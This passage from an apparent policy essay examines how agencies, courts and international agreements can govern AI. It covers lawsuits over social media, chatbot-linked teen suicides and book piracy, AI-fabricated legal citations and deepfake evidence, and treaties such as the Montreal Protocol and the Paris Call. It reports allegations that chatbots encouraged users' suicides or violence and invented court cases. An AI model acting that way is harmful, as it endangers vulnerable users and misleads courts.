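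The democratic argument for the ruling is that voters choose the president, so a commissioner whom the president can dismiss answers indirectly to voters. But a presidential election is a very blunt way to supervise an AI regulator, and it becomes blunter if voters know less about what the regulator has done.

Congress could still require a minimum number of members, or votes from both parties, before a commission acts, though the Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could slow an agency down or stop it from acting at all. Notice and comment also provides some stability, because an agency usually has to go through it again to repeal a rule. A president could dismiss every commissioner in a day, but the Senate would normally have to confirm their successors, who would then need months to undo the old rules and would have to give reasons that satisfy a court. If fake comments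 discredit notice and comment, agencies lose some of that stability as well as a way of hearing from the public.

### What rule by experts costs

Agencies generally do best on knowledge and power, two of the six questions to ask of an institution. In June the US government acted three days after Fable 5's release, without waiting for the public to form an opinion. If the model had been as dangerous as officials feared, that speed could have prevented serious harm.

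Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking tests, it would help attackers, and developers could train models to pass them. An exam board keeps its questions secret for a similar reason, but it still publishes the syllabus, the pass mark and the way to appeal. The government could do much the same for AI by publishing who makes the decision, under which law, how long it may take and how to challenge it, none of which would help attackers. Without this information, even people who are willing to leave the matter to experts are deferring blindly, in Lafont's sense.

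Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, is a danger because those companies have much of the knowledge and equipment that regulators need. After the June dispute, Anthropic offered to have its technical staff work alongside government testers and to supply them with computing power. It is also drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and hopes it will become the basis for industry-wide rules. These arrangements may well produce better tests than the government could manage alone. But a tester who relies on a company's engineers and computers may find it hard to fail its model. Smaller firms will also have to follow a standard written by the largest companies.

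The opposite danger is that the government uses its power over releases to reward friends and punish critics. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Anthropic's models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Officials gave a separate security reason for the export order and lifted it within three weeks, but outsiders can't tell whether it was retaliation. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other.

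A company might comply with a government demand even if it is unlawful. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during its standoff with the administration, and that open hostility could have interfered with the sale. If companies comply because a fight would hurt their business, no judge rules on whether the government had the authority to make the demand. The auditing promises in September's White House Accord are also voluntary, so they don't settle that question either.

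Of the drawbacks of rule by experts, mistakes may be the hardest for the public to see. Suppose that 2 of every 100 new models are dangerous. A good agency that catches 95% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones would block about seven models, five of them safe. A poor agency that catches only half of the dangerous models and wrongly blocks the same share of safe ones would block about six, again five of them safe. The two agencies would look almost identical from outside, but the poor one would let one dangerous model through, and people might not find out until someone used it.

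In the Fable 5 case, nearly all the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the order was a mistake. The government may have had better evidence, but it hasn't published it. Air-crash investigators face a similar problem, because the airlines and manufacturers that know the most also have the most to lose. The investigators deal with this by publishing their own findings. Congress could require an independent body to investigate whenever the government blocks a model, and to publish its findings once the company has fixed the flaw.

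## Courts and governing by lawsuit

Congress passed its first major car safety law in 1966, half a century after courts started making manufacturers pay for defective cars. In 1916 New York's highest court ruled for Donald MacPherson, who had an accident when a wooden wheel on his Buick collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and sold the car to a dealer, so it argued that it owed MacPherson nothing. The judges held Buick responsible because it could have found the defect by inspecting the wheel. The ruling gave carmakers a good reason to inspect their wheels, though no statute required them to.

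Courts can govern AI through lawsuits. Someone who has been harmed sues an AI company. If the judge lets the case go ahead, each side must hand over relevant documents, which can show what the company knew and when. A ruling or, much more often, a settlement then puts a price on what the company did, and its competitors may change their products to avoid a similar payment.

The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for negligence in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Let *B* be the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it, and *L* the loss if the accident happens. A company that skips the precaution is negligent if:

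*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a filter costs $2 million a year, and without it a chatbot has a 10% chance each year of causing $50 million in harm. The expected harm is $5 million a year, more than the filter costs, so leaving it out is negligent. Juries rarely do this calculation, but the same reasoning applies to products that no legislator has heard of.

### What courts need from the public

Courts could probably keep hearing lawsuits for years after public debate about AI had become much worse. A lawsuit needs a plaintiff, a lawyer and a judge. Many American injury lawyers charge nothing unless they win, so the plaintiff doesn't have to be rich, and the judge has to deal with the case even if no voter cares about it. Both sides can question each other's witnesses under oath.

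Courts still depend on the public for jurors and, in many places, for judges. In 38 US states, judges on the highest court face voters at some point. In 2004 a coal executive, Don Blankenship, spent $3 million to help elect a judge to West Virginia's highest court while his company prepared to appeal a $50 million verdict. The judge later joined a 3–2 majority that overturned the verdict, and in 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled that he should have stepped aside. West Virginia is one of eight states that sued OpenAI in their own courts in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Misleading AI ads could matter more in an obscure judicial election than in a Senate race, because voters know so little about the judicial candidates.

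Courts also need people to comply. The Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, but ten years later only about 1% of Black children in the South went to school with white children (Gerald Rosenberg, *The Hollow Hope*, 1991). Courts can enforce an order more easily against a company with offices and bank accounts in California than against thousands of school boards. But an order would do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

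### The social-media trials

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent towards Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. The jury awarded her $6 million. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers attacked the design of the apps instead, including endless scrolling and constant notifications. They also used Meta's documents, including one that said that to win over teens "we must bring them in as tweens", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

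The legal theory could still fail. The trial judge rejected the Section 230 defence and refused a new trial in June, as Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports, but both companies decided to appeal.

Six million dollars is trivial for Meta, but about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending, and at $6 million each they would cost $12 billion. In August, less than ten days into the trial of a lawsuit brought by four states, Meta agreed to pay 47 states and several other governments up to $17.1 billion. It admitted no wrongdoing, and individuals and school districts can still sue.

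The settlement also requires Meta to change its products. By default, people under 18 will get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and no access between midnight and 6am, and only a parent can lift these limits, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers and check users' ages, but it can keep endless scrolling. Most of these duties last ten years, and an independent auditor will monitor them, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

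About $5 billion of the settlement money depends on whether YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar obligations. If they do, Meta's daily limit also drops to one hour. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jennifer King of Stanford, who sees the settlement as a warning to AI developers that they won't have five to seven years to work out how to treat children.

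### Two deaths and the chatbot cases

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after long and intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. That October, she sued the company, its founders and Google, which had rehired the founders. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words as speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the case proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case.

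Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. Garcia's lawsuit probably contributed, but the company also cited news reports and questions from regulators. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy after what it called "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

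The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. They asked the court to make OpenAI verify users' ages, refuse questions about methods of self-harm, and warn people about psychological dependency, according to Carrier Management (2025). On the day they sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, and a month later it introduced parental controls, though no judge had ordered either step. The Senate and the Federal Trade Commission were also asking about chatbots and children that September, so it is hard to know how much the lawsuit achieved by itself.

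OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, saying the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). A California court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, and by July there were about two dozen. Plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Late in the year, the families still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

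### A price for pirated books

The largest payment by an AI company so far came from a copyright case. Three writers sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying books to train its Claude models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that building a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* reports.

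The settlement comes to about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for most infringements, so a trial could have cost Anthropic between about $375 million and $75 billion. The settlement was four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. It was less than 1% of Anthropic's valuation when the company agreed to pay.

Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but can still train on books it buys. It had already started moving towards buying and scanning printed books, and had hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project six months before the writers sued. The settlement may mainly affect other developers, who now know roughly what piracy costs. But a settlement sets no binding precedent, and a rich company could treat $3,000 a book as an ordinary expense.

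### Harms that courts handle badly

Courts usually act only after someone has been harmed, and the person suing must have standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages for this, because the agency had not sent the other people's files to any business. By that standard, someone who thinks chatbots are narrowing public debate would have almost no chance in court.

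Causation is just as hard to prove when a harm is spread across many people. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's users would have had a mental breakdown anyway, and the chatbot raises that number to 130. If nothing distinguishes the 130 people, each has a 23% chance of being one of the 30 the chatbot harmed. A court that requires proof that the chatbot more likely than not caused the harm would reject all 130 claims. Chat logs can help because they show what the chatbot told a particular person, which is one reason the suicide cases are easier to bring than, say, a case about declining trust in elections.

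When a chatbot user commits a crime, the company's link to the victim is less direct. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University claims ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Damages deter catastrophes poorly because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is $10 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $50 billion to prevent the disaster, even though doing so would spare society $100 billion in expected harm. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial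 Intelligence* (2024) that courts should award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. That could help if a smaller accident happens before a catastrophe.

State attorneys general can sometimes act earlier, since consumer laws often let them sue over a misleading safety claim without proving that the claim injured anyone. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October mainly accuse it of making unfounded safety claims. Iowa also objects to how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, as Bernard and Hendrix note.

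Lawsuits are slow, too. Kaley was six when she started using YouTube and 20 when she won. The Raines' complaint concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, before any jury had heard a case about it.

Courts can also reach different results. Counting Florida's earlier suit, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims against OpenAI. In a copyright case, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled two days after Alsup, in the same federal district, that training on books without permission would often be illegal because AI-written books could flood the market. A company that wants to obey the law may have to wait years for a higher court to settle what the law requires.

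### Invented cases and fake witnesses

AI also makes the courts' work harder. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such fabrications. It had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025, and during that year the pace of new entries rose from about two a week to two or three a day. More than half involved people without a lawyer.

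Judges don't catch every fabrication. In 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce case because it relied on cases that did not exist. That autumn two federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing serious errors.

Fake evidence is rarer but could do more damage. In September 2025 a California judge dismissed a housing case after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. Lawyers can also exploit the liar's dividend by suggesting that real evidence is fake. In 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash, Tesla's lawyers suggested that recordings of Elon Musk praising the company's driver-assistance system might be deepfakes. The judge called this "deeply troubling" because it would let any famous person avoid responsibility for what they had said.

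Under federal rules, a party introducing a recording needs only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that it is genuine. In August 2025 the federal judiciary asked for comments on a proposed Rule 707, which would hold AI-generated analysis presented without an expert to the same reliability standards as expert testimony. It doesn't cover deepfakes, for which the drafting committee kept a separate rule in reserve. Federal rule changes usually take about three years. States can move faster. Since August 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers to take reasonable care to check whether their evidence is authentic. California gave its courts until December 2025 to ban generative AI or adopt a policy for its use.

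Many people went to court without lawyers long before chatbots. A 2015 National Center for State Courts study of ten urban counties found that at least one side lacked a lawyer in about three-quarters of civil cases. For a tenant facing eviction, a chatbot may be the only affordable legal help, so an increase in filings by people without lawyers is partly good news. But a judge can't skim a motion as an agency might skim a form letter. If a tenant can produce ten pages in ten minutes and the judge needs an hour to check them, everyone waits longer, including other tenants.

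### Why people accept rulings they dislike

One side loses in a typical lawsuit, so courts need people to accept decisions they think are wrong. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Those who thought the police or courts had treated them fairly were more likely to see the authorities as legitimate, and their sense of fair treatment mattered more than whether they got the result they wanted. Being able to tell their side was an important part of fair treatment. Because these were survey answers, people who already respected the courts may have been quicker to call them fair.

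Few people take part in a trial, and most learn about courts second-hand. The political scientists James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira argue that people who know more about the US Supreme Court tend to support it more, because they learn to see it as different from ordinary politics. But in *Losing legitimacy* (2024), Gibson found that the Court's 2022 abortion ruling had damaged its legitimacy, although earlier research had suggested that single decisions rarely do. According to Gallup, the share of Americans with confidence in their courts fell from 59% in 2020 to 35% in 2024.

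People mostly still obey court orders, so courts can apparently lose a lot of trust before they stop working. If Tyler is right, courts can protect the trust they still have by giving people a fair hearing, even people who know little law. Invented cases and fake videos are dangerous partly because they make hearings less fair.

### Who should make the rules for teenagers?

A common objection is that judges should not make policy for a majority that never asked them to. Platformer argues that Congress should decide whether apps may send teenagers late-night notifications. In his opinion column *Getting to 'yes' on safe social media for teens*, Zweifel-Keegan writes that the Meta settlement achieved something lawmakers had long wanted but could not require. The settlement's supporters would call that a success, while its critics see a few lawyers getting round the legislature.

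The philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a deeper version of this objection in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). He asks why, when citizens disagree in good faith about rights, a handful of judges' votes should count for more than those of elected representatives. But he was writing about courts that strike down laws, while in most of the chatbot cases courts are filling a gap that a legislature could fill itself. In 1996, for example, Congress passed Section 230 partly to reverse a 1995 New York ruling that held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's post. The attorneys general also have some democratic authority, since voters elect them in 43 states.

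Courts are also badly placed to weigh the interests of people who are not part of a case. The legal theorist Lon Fuller compared some disputes to a spider's web, in which pulling one strand changes the tension in all the others. A strict rule about conversations on suicide might save one teenager but cut off another who has nobody else to talk to and no lawyer in the case.

However, a lawsuit can give an affected person a hearing that no poll provides. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend, just released from a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to threaten her. The following Monday a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Even if 90% of Americans opposed blocking accounts, the judge would have had to consider the danger to her.

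A jury is also a small group of citizens who deliberate. The twelve jurors in Kaley's case spent five weeks hearing engineers, therapists and Mark Zuckerberg, while each side's lawyers attacked the other's evidence. Few voters will ever study an AI policy so closely. The jurors then deliberated and reached a verdict with legal force, which a mini-public's report usually lacks. John Gastil and colleagues found in *The Jury and Democracy* (2010) that people who had rarely voted became more likely to vote after deliberating on a criminal jury.

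Deliberation doesn't always make juries wiser. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman ran more than 500 mock juries for *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000) and found that discussion usually raised awards above what the median juror had favoured beforehand. Real juries also decide very few cases. The share of federal civil cases ending in trial fell from 11.5% in 1962 to 1.8% in 2002, according to Marc Galanter's *The Vanishing Trial* (2004). Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that the second Los Angeles social-media trial ended during jury selection, when the last defendant, Snap, settled.

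### What governing by lawsuit costs

Settlements replace the jury, the most democratic part of a court, with a private bargain. The Daily Journal reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers received the Meta agreement at 6am and entered it as a binding judgment later that day. She was unsure whether teenagers could get round the controls, but did not want to prolong a very complicated case "for a tweak". The agreement will affect millions of teenagers for up to ten years, but it gives neither them nor their parents a right to sue if Meta breaks it. The governments that signed it can go back to court, so accountability depends on whether their attorneys general stay interested.

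The public may also learn too little to judge whether a settlement works. Meta's auditor will publish only summaries. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported in January that court documents in the Character.AI cases disclosed none of the settlement terms. *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial* (Patton, 2026) reports that YouTube's settlement in June was also confidential. Secrecy can help a grieving family, and some families would get less money without it. But it also keeps other parents from learning what went wrong and other developers from learning what conduct to avoid. Since 1990 Florida has barred its courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard. A similar rule for AI could keep the family's name and the payment private while requiring disclosure of what the chatbot did and what the company agreed to change.

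## International bodies and agreements between states

A court in California can order a company with offices there to change its chatbot, but it has no authority over a developer that trains its models in Beijing and does no business in the United States. Governments have to agree on common rules to regulate both companies. Few voters follow such negotiations, and no electorate chooses the people who run the World Trade Organization (WTO) or the International Monetary Fund. International bodies have worked without broad informed consent for decades, so their record gives some idea of what governments could still do about AI if the public became less able to deliberate.

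### Judging bodies that nobody elects

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane reject the view that an international body is legitimate simply because states have agreed to it. Many governments violate their own people's rights, so they have no legitimacy to pass on when they sign a treaty. Consent from democracies counts for more, but a weak democracy may have little choice, since it would lose a lot of trade by staying out of the WTO. Democratic governments also tend to ignore the interests of foreigners.

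Buchanan and Keohane don't think global democracy is the answer either. People around the world do not form a public that regularly discusses common problems, and they don't agree that they need a world government. Their own standard has five parts:

- **Consent of democratic states.** Democracies that respect rights should keep consenting, for example by reaffirming a treaty from time to time.
- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The body must not persist in violating basic human rights, such as the right to physical security.
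- **Comparative benefit.** It should provide something states could not get without it, and no feasible alternative should do much better.
- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct should roughly match its stated goals and procedures. The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq failed this test, because more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates.
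- **Openness to outside challenge.** It should publish its reasons and enough information for outsiders to dispute its performance and even its goals.

A body that fails one of the middle three may still deserve support if the alternative is bad enough and the body is able and willing to improve.

Openness matters so much because outsiders can rarely check the other conditions directly. Buchanan and Keohane compare them to someone buying a used car from a seller who won't let a mechanic look at it. The refusal is itself a good reason to suspect the car. Officials also don't know which scientist or campaign group holds what damaging information, so they have a reason to behave well even when nobody seems to be watching.

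Like Pettit's argument about the power to object, this standard could still work if public debate declined moderately, because it relies on a fairly small number of competent outsiders. In a later lecture, Keohane even adapted it to places without "genuine democratic publics". But outsiders can only expose failures, and Buchanan and Keohane leave punishment mostly to national legislatures, whose members answer to voters. If voters can no longer tell what their government has agreed to, a democracy's consent loses much of what made it more valuable than a dictatorship's.

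### What people think of international bodies

Lisa Dellmuth, Jonas Tallberg and two colleagues compared how citizens and elites in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States viewed six international bodies, including the UN, the World Health Organization and the WTO. The elites included civil servants, party politicians, business leaders, journalists and researchers. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that the elites generally had more confidence in these bodies than other citizens did, and that Dellmuth and her colleagues think this gap could make international cooperation less democratic and less effective.

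Negotiators mostly deal with other members of the elite, so they can easily overestimate how welcome an agreement will be at home. In *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) found that citizens' views of international bodies varied between countries and over time, with no general long-run decline. The gap between elite and public opinion therefore does not mean that the public is turning away from these bodies.

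In the conclusion to the same book, Dellmuth and Tallberg also report that people adjust their opinions of an international body when elites publicly praise or criticise it. Their earlier experiments with nearly 10,000 people, published as *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2021), found that criticism had more effect than praise, and that governments and civil society groups influenced people more than the bodies themselves did. An international AI agency would therefore struggle to defend its own reputation. One hostile president could do more harm than its press office could repair, especially if few people knew enough about the agency's work to judge the criticism.

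### How the Montreal Protocol succeeded

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in fridges and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. The first version required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, and later versions banned them. Every UN member has joined. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

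The public understood ozone depletion only roughly. Ann Bostrom and colleagues found in *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (1994) that many Americans confused the hole in the ozone layer with the greenhouse effect. But people didn't need to understand atmospheric chemistry to see that more ultraviolet light meant more skin cancer, and many Americans had stopped buying CFC sprays before the government banned most of them in 1978. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0.

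Several conditions made agreement easier:

- **Few producers.** A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could watch a few factories instead of millions of fridges.
- **Substitutes.** Companies could develop replacement gases, and DuPont could hope to sell them. It had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, so the prospect of regulation helped create them.
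- **Visible harm.** British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and satellite images made it easy to picture. Researchers confirmed that CFCs were the cause only around the time governments signed, so the hole probably helped more with the later, stricter cuts.

The drafters also discouraged countries from staying out. Members had to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members, and the protocol could take effect only after countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Poorer countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, money to help them switch. A two-thirds vote of members can tighten the limits on gases the protocol already covers, even for countries that voted against the change. This let members respond quickly to new science, but a parliament that approved the original limits might never vote on the stricter ones.

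Frontier AI shares the first condition, at least for now, because few companies can train the most capable models. Open-weight models, however, have no equivalent of a factory that inspectors could monitor. AI also lacks an obvious substitute. A safer refrigerant keeps food just as cold, but a company that gives up a more capable model may lose customers, and a government that does so may fear losing a war. No AI harm has yet been as easy to picture as the ozone hole.

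### What Europe paid for late consent

European governments built their union for decades under what political scientists call a permissive consensus, in which most voters paid little attention and left the decisions to their leaders. According to openDemocracy, governments almost never asked for people's explicit approval but could count on a basic level of unspoken support.

That changed after the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which turned a mainly economic community into a more political one and prepared the way for the euro. In *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009), the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks describe a shift to a "constraining dissensus". Europe had become an issue in elections and referendums, so the preferences of the public and national parties now decided how far integration could go. People's sense of identity, which a government can't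 change by showing them better trade figures, also mattered a great deal.

Danish voters narrowly rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and accepted it a year later, after Denmark won exemptions, including one from joining the euro. In 2005, 55% of French voters and 62% of Dutch voters rejected a proposed European constitution. Governments put most of its contents into the Lisbon Treaty, on which only Ireland held a referendum. Irish voters rejected the treaty and then approved it in a second vote. People who had voted no in France could reasonably conclude that their vote had made little difference. In 2016, 52% of British voters chose to leave the EU. Britain's official budget forecaster expects leaving to make the country about 4% less productive in the long run than if it had stayed.

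Andrew Moravcsik, another scholar of European integration, argues that this politicisation has had little effect on policy. Hooghe and Marks (2019), in *What the rise of radical nationalism tells us*, reply that radical nationalism has had a marked effect on the EU. The Lisbon Treaty fits Moravcsik's view fairly well, but Brexit is hard to call a small effect.

Seeking voters' consent late did harm partly because they had little left to choose. In the 1960s, a debate about farm prices or migration could have changed a single policy, but by 2016 British voters had to accept or reject membership as a whole. Yet holding more referendums earlier might have left Europe with a smaller union, or none, rather than a more popular one. Norwegian voters refused to join in 1972 and again in 1994.

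A treaty on testing whether AI models can help people make bioweapons would probably be more like the Montreal Protocol, while an agreement on how fast AI may replace workers would be more like European integration. Governments could perhaps agree on that pace without much public debate, but the debate would likely start once people lost something they valued.

### What states have agreed on AI

Four international initiatives on AI show how little is binding so far:

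| Initiative | What is binding | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Nothing; the panel reports evidence and governments discuss it | Nobody |
| Council of Europe convention | Duties for the states that ratify, once enough have done so | Mainly those states' own authorities and courts |
| UN framework proposed by Guterres | Nothing, since governments have not agreed on a text | Undecided |
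| Paris Call | Nothing; it is a political declaration | National authorities, where national law already contains the same duty |

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts review research on AI each year but don't recommend particular policies. According to Xinhua, Guterres says the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, while the dialogue gives each a voice. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel could become the kind of informed outsider that Buchanan and Keohane want, though it can't make a company hand over data.

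In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, calls its convention the first internationally binding legal text on AI. Members must take steps to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. But they have a lot of freedom in how they apply the convention to private companies, and it exempts national security.

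Signing the Council of Europe's AI convention doesn't make it binding. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe. In mid-2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no date for it to take effect for the EU. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, which needed the biggest consumers of CFCs to join before it could take effect, the convention could enter into force without any country that is home to a leading AI developer.

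On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres called for a global framework within a year. He also wants countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports. A secretary-general can't order states to do any of this. The Security Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them. Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

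On 21 September, leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The more detailed Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries as signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A day later, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out one company, Sakana AI. The declaration was still open to new signatures, which may explain the extra countries.

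Developers that signed the Paris Call promise to disclose known risks, to be able to shut down models within their control, and to support outside testing "where appropriate". Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their safety tests in a standard format, which could help outsiders a good deal if they do it. They also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so the strength of this commitment depends on those standards.

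*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed on no common limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Anthropic and OpenAI did sign, so they have made promises to foreign governments that the US government has not made.

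### Does a decline at home matter less here?

Negotiators need much less from the public than legislators do. They can work out in private how to define a dangerous model, and secrecy sometimes helps. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by David Stasavage showing that open bargaining encourages representatives to take aggressive positions for their audience, which makes talks more likely to break down. If public debate became angrier and less accurate, diplomats could still meet and draft a text.

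Negotiators can agree on a treaty that then fails to win approval at home. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can always block it. The 34 senators from the 17 smallest states represent only about 7% of Americans, so a misleading campaign could defeat a treaty without persuading most of the country. A treaty could also fail despite the support of a well-informed majority. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate agreement that placed no limits on developing countries, and President Clinton never sent it the Kyoto Protocol.

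A US president can avoid a Senate vote by making an executive agreement, but the next president can leave it just as easily. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

A decline in public deliberation can do more damage to an international agreement than to a national law, because the agreement needs support in several countries at once. Suppose an AI treaty is useful only if five countries ratify it, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all five ratify is then 59%. If poorer public debate lowers each country's chance to 80%, the joint chance falls to 33%, a drop of 26 percentage points compared with 10 for a country acting alone.

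After ratification, governments still have to pass laws, pay inspectors and punish their own companies, and voters may object to all of it. The Montreal Protocol reduced this risk by making it expensive for countries to stay out. Governments could do something similar for AI by limiting sales of advanced chips to countries that refuse inspections, though the countries that make the chips would then have most of the power.

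Public debate matters less while diplomats are writing an agreement than it does once the agreement imposes burdens on people. Governments that expect public debate to decline therefore have a reason to ratify early. A treaty that already has inspectors and trade penalties can probably survive a decade of poor public debate, whereas a single bad month may be enough to defeat one that still needs 67 votes in the US Senate.

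### States without free public debate

Some governments that don't allow free public debate still keep international agreements. In 1987 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to destroy their medium-range land-based missiles. Soviet citizens had no real say, but by 1991 their government had destroyed more than 1,800 missiles, which American inspectors verified. An autocrat doesn't have to worry about the next election, so a promise from Beijing may last longer than one from Washington. On this view, AI governance between states depends on shared interests and good inspections, not on the quality of public debate in each country.

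One objection is that such an agreement lacks legitimacy even if it works. By Buchanan and Keohane's reasoning, a government that abuses its people can't justify a rule to them by signing it. Its signature may still justify the rule to people elsewhere, who benefit if a dangerous model stays off the market.

A practical objection is that states can cheat on agreements more easily where nobody may ask questions. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and no Soviet newspaper could investigate. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible.

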